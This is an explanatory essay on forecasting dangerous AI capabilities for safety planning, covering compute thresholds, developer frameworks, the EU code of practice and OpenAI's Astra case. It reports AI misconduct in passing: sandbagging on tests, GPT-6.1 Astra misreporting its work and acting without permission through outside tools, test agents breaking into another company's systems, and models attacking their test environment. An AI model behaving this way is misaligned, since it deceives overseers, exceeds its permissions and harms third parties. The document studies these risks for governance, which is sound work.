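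Testing a model's abilities comes closest to measuring how dangerous it is, and can identify a dangerous small model that a compute threshold would miss. But Heim and Koessler list several reasons not to use tests as the first filter. Good tests are expensive, small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. Above all, a model can't be tested until it has been trained. A law that relied on tests alone would also need some way to decide which of the thousands of existing models to test.

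"Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods, is meant to combine the advantages of both. Heim and Koessler consider it promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. The disagreement over how fast methods improve shows why. After three years, a regulator should multiply a model's compute by about 4 if methods improve by 1.6× a year, but by 216,000 if they improve by 60× a year.

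Most practical proposals combine two criteria, and a law's coverage depends on whether both must be met or either is enough. California requires both high compute and high revenue for its strictest duties, which spares start-ups, even one with a dangerous model. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model that is below the compute threshold if it has an equivalent impact. That power could fill much of the gap that worries Hooker, but only if the Commission finds out about such models and decides to use it.

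## Using capability forecasts in safety planning

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3, a stronger set of safeguards for models that pass certain levels of ability. ASL-3 includes protection against theft of a model's parameters and filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic first applied it seven months later, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If a developer starts preparing such safeguards only after a test shows that a model is dangerous, the model may lack adequate protection for months. Developers therefore have to estimate when their models will reach a dangerous level of ability.

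Developers need a forecast's range of dates as well as its best guess. If safeguards take six months to build, a developer who starts six months before the median forecast date will be late half the time. To be late only one time in ten, it has to start six months before the date by which it sees a 10% chance of the ability appearing. That date can be much earlier than the median. On METR's figures, a model with a time horizon of 160 hours could have arrived any time from May 2026 to September 2028. If 160 hours were the dangerous level, a developer who wanted to be ready for the earliest date would have had to start in November 2025, before Anthropic released the model that forecast is based on.

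### Thresholds and margins in the developers' frameworks

Most developers organise their safety plans around capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that trigger extra safeguards once a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by over 100 experts (summarised on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy).

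OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each kind of danger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. OpenAI can therefore test for High capability after training and still have time to act. Testing for Critical capability only after training would be too late, so the company has to rely on tests of partly trained models or on a forecast.

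OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in 2026, explains how the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold for a dangerous ability. OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. Low scores can help rule out the ability. Experts investigate when a model scores high, because a high score doesn't prove that it has the ability. OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The company also allows a safety margin, though not a numerical one. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

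Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, the third concerns AI systems with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth concerns automated research. A model reaches the fourth threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

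Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as two years' normal progress in one year. If compute normally grows 3× a year and algorithmic efficiency also grows 3×, effective compute grows 9×, so the threshold would be 9 × 9 = 81× in one year. Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. METR recently estimated that progress is about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at the threshold, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if METR's baseline is the right one, this estimate is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it has been hard to make precise.

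Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds below its "critical capability levels" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity level but not the level itself.

| Developer | When it reassesses | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, and an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | No fixed size |
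| OpenAI | Before deployment, with a decision every six months on whether to update its report on its most capable models | Has treated a threshold as reached when it could not rule it out |
| Google DeepMind | Regular tests, and extra ones for unusually large gains | Alert thresholds below the critical levels |

### When tests followed compute

Earlier frameworks tied tests to growth in effective compute. According to the change log in Anthropic's current policy, the 2024 version called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The post-training limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made its teams spend their time repeating tests instead of improving them. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three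 months of fine-tuning progress.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the time between tests at each fourfold rise is

ln(4) / ln(5) ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months.

Anthropic's original policy also had a sixfold buffer. The idea was that the alarm should go off while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model just misses the alarm in one test and grows fourfold before the next. That leaves a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5, which is about three months of growth. Better methods shorten both periods:

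| Assumed growth in effective compute | Time between tests at each 4× rise | Time left after the late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year (more compute only) | 10.3 months | 3.0 months |
| 12.5× a year (methods also improve 2.5×) | 6.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 50× a year (methods also improve 10×) | 4.3 months | 1.2 months |

Even three months would be less than half the time between Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3 and its first use.

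A single post-training improvement can exceed the safety buffer between two tests. Suppose a model narrowly avoids triggering the alarm. Over the next five months, the developer doubles its training compute, then adds a post-training technique that improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, which is at the low end of the measured gains. The combined gain is 2 × 5 = 10, well beyond the sixfold buffer. But training compute has only doubled, so a rule based on training compute alone would not require another test for about five months.

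Counting effective compute would help only if somebody had already measured the technique's effect, which requires testing the model. The six-month limit on post-training improvements would trigger a test about a month after the jump in this example. If the technique had arrived in the first month, the wait would have been five months.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It instead asked its teams for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. This avoids false precision, but outsiders cannot easily check whether an informal estimate left a large enough safety margin.

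Calendar intervals are simpler, but the progress made during each one depends on how fast the field is moving. With time horizons doubling every 129 days, the frontier horizon would grow about 1.6-fold between risk reports three months apart and 2.7-fold between reports six months apart. Anthropic's rules partly address this by requiring an extra analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

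### The forecasts that the EU asks for

The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these private estimates into a formal duty. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Measure 1.1 of the safety and security chapter requires a developer's framework to define risk tiers and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

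The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It can draw on surveys and on joint forecasts with other developers, and the developer must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. A probability distribution would be the most useful form, because a planner could see the date by which the capability has a 10% chance of arriving, as well as the median date. It would also let regulators score the forecast later, as the organisers of forecasting contests do.

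Developers have to give the Commission's AI Office their full frameworks but can publish summaries, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. This summary describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons, but gives no dates by which OpenAI expects its models to reach the next tier. The public therefore cannot use it to check how well OpenAI forecasts its models' capabilities, though the company may have given the AI Office dates.

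A model can also reach the highest tier. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that one of its models had reached the company's Critical threshold, which is worded almost the same as its highest cyber tier. Forecasting when a model will exceed the highest tier already reached is therefore meaningless for cyberattacks until OpenAI adds a fourth tier.

The code's signatories also meet regularly with the Commission. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how evidence from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. Such evidence could also show whether reaching a tier makes the expected harm more likely, which forecasts of test scores cannot show.

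### How OpenAI reached its Critical threshold

OpenAI prepared for cybersecurity risks successfully in some respects but incompletely in others. Coulton (2025) reported in Bloomberg in December that the company was planning as though new models could reach the High level. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so it had almost two months' notice. It had taken a similar approach to biology in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold.

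Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical. A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

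OpenAI had known since at least 2023, when it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, that a model might reach the Critical level. But when it rewrote the framework in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to move much of its research to more secure systems while that research was under way.

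OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much a late forecast can disrupt development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much inference compute as the activity being monitored. The delay was partly due to a separate incident, in which agents running a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident, so the late forecast does not explain the whole delay.

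### Benchmarks as stand-ins for danger

The methods in earlier sections forecast benchmark scores, but a capability threshold usually describes something that no benchmark measures directly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that a model is strong but not how strong, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI declared Astra Critical only after this work.

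A forecaster who had correctly predicted the ExploitBench score would still not have known whether Astra was Critical. To forecast whether a model will reach that threshold, a developer would need a history of expert assessments, but these are slow and expensive, and few models have had them.

The connection between test scores and harm is even less certain in biology. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report found that models can help with laboratory instructions and troubleshooting. It also found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real danger, because making a weapon involves practical obstacles that a model cannot remove. Developers do not yet have settled tests for some dangers. In 2025, OpenAI included among these long-range autonomy and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging would also make forecasts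 of other abilities unreliable, because the scores they are based on would be too low.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose setting capability thresholds by working backwards from harm. A developer or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model how an attack could happen, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and set the capability threshold there. Other industries already have numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be at most one in a billion per hour of flight.

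Some researchers recommend that developers base most decisions on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. An aircraft maker can draw on long records of how parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks. A forecast of when AI will become unacceptably dangerous therefore has two large sources of error: when an ability will arrive, and what level of that ability is too dangerous.

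### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of ability forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the October release. A forecast of rising ability would have been right about the new model, which was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*.

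Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest about what it had and had not done. It had also become more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

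Past behaviour would have been a poor guide too. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best kept to what people wanted and allowed. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Someone extrapolating from those results would have expected the next version to behave at least as well. The tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may have measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but two models are far too few to show a trend anyway.

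Behaviour is probably harder to forecast than ability because it depends on which actions developers reward in post-training, not just on the amount of compute. A reward for finishing tasks can also encourage a model to ignore limits or misreport its work. Developers can change these rewards between versions. No one has a scaling law for honesty comparable to Hoffmann's formula for the loss.

Capability thresholds would not have stopped this release by themselves. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, and a model can have that ability without using it. In August, the company began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which it acknowledged went beyond its existing framework. Safety planning therefore needs to allow time in case a model fails its alignment tests, even when the capability forecast was accurate.

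### Models that outsiders cannot test

The strongest models may never appear in public data. Outside forecasters fit their trends to released models, so they may learn late, or never, that a developer's internal models have passed a threshold. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's cyber abilities before its release only because OpenAI chose to announce them.

Anthropic's risk reports must cover internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. But Anthropic decides which models meet that description and can remove sensitive details from the public version. A full outside review is required only if the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

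Another partial solution is to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. They can examine safeguards and unreleased systems that outsiders with ordinary access would not see. That should improve measurements of present models, but four organisations cannot replace the many forecasters who use public scores, and confidentiality limits what the assessors can share.

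### The cost of false alarms and misses

How likely a dangerous ability must be before a developer prepares for it depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose preparation costs c whether or not the ability appears, and prevents a loss of M if it does. If p is the probability that it will appear in time to matter, preparation is worthwhile on average when

p × M > c, or p > c / M.

If the loss is 20 times the cost of preparing, the developer should prepare at any probability above 5%. The decision can depend on whose forecast the developer uses. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold and AI experts gave it 8.6%, so a developer following this rule would have prepared early only if it used the experts' forecast. If the safeguards could prevent only half of the loss, the cutoff would rise to 10%, and neither forecast would have been high enough. AI did win gold, although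 that was not dangerous.

False alarms can be common even when an alarm works well. Suppose one new model in 20 crosses a threshold, and the alarm detects 90% of them but also goes off for 9% of harmless models. The share of alarms that are real would be

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.09) ≈ 34%.

About two in three alarms would be false, but responding to every alarm would still make sense if a miss were more than three times as bad as a response. The 9% comes from the upper limit in Howe's experiments with tiny networks. No one has measured the rate for frontier models, where each threshold crossing happens once and a developer cannot observe what would have happened without it.

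OpenAI's monitoring of Astra also errs towards caution. When the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A needless pause of a few hours does little harm compared with a break-in.

A false alarm does more harm when the safety measures it triggers last longer. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by specialists who defend computer systems. If those specialists find flaws more slowly, attackers have longer to exploit them, so too much caution can also do harm. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to take later alarms less seriously.

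Failing to forecast a dangerous ability can cause irreversible harm. A developer can restrict its own service after discovering a danger, but it can't recall parameters that it has published or that someone has stolen. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to act early when protecting parameters against theft and deciding whether to publish them.

### Acting early or waiting for measurements

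The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes faster than evidence emerges about its risks and about which safeguards work. Policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to harm.

In February 2026, the report found that AI mainly helped cyberattackers prepare and that AI systems were not yet carrying out attacks fully autonomously. Six months later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was able to do so. Both could be right, because the report described real attacks and OpenAI described tests. But a government that waited for real autonomous attacks before acting would have had no protection in place when a model first became capable of them.

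People who favour acting early can also point to the forecasting record, in which most of the large errors about AI abilities were underestimates. A developer who plans for the median forecast is therefore likely to be late more than half the time. Some early work is useful even if the forecast is wrong, since better protection against theft also protects the developer's current models.

Supporters of waiting can point to thresholds that turned out to be badly chosen. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for models with certain abilities to operate and copy themselves autonomously. In 2024, Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had originally set, did not justify ASL-3, and made them a trigger for more testing instead. Changing the rule would have taken much longer if it had been written into law. Koessler and colleagues write that a focus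 on risk could help avoid problems such as premature safety measures. Safeguards designed after testing can also address the model's actual behavior, which for GPT-6.1 Astra differed from what its abilities alone suggested.

Waiting for measurements is safe only if the developer will stop when the results are bad. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A late forecast would then have delayed Anthropic without reducing safety, provided that the company kept its promise and its tests worked.

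In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower ones. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will determine the pace of development and the world may be less safe. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to a delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In other cases, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

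Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. The two companies had different models and safeguards, so both decisions could have been reasonable. But both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a pause that looks easy in a planning document is harder to accept when a competitor is about to release its next model. A developer therefore needs to start on the safeguards earlier if it is less certain that it would stop.
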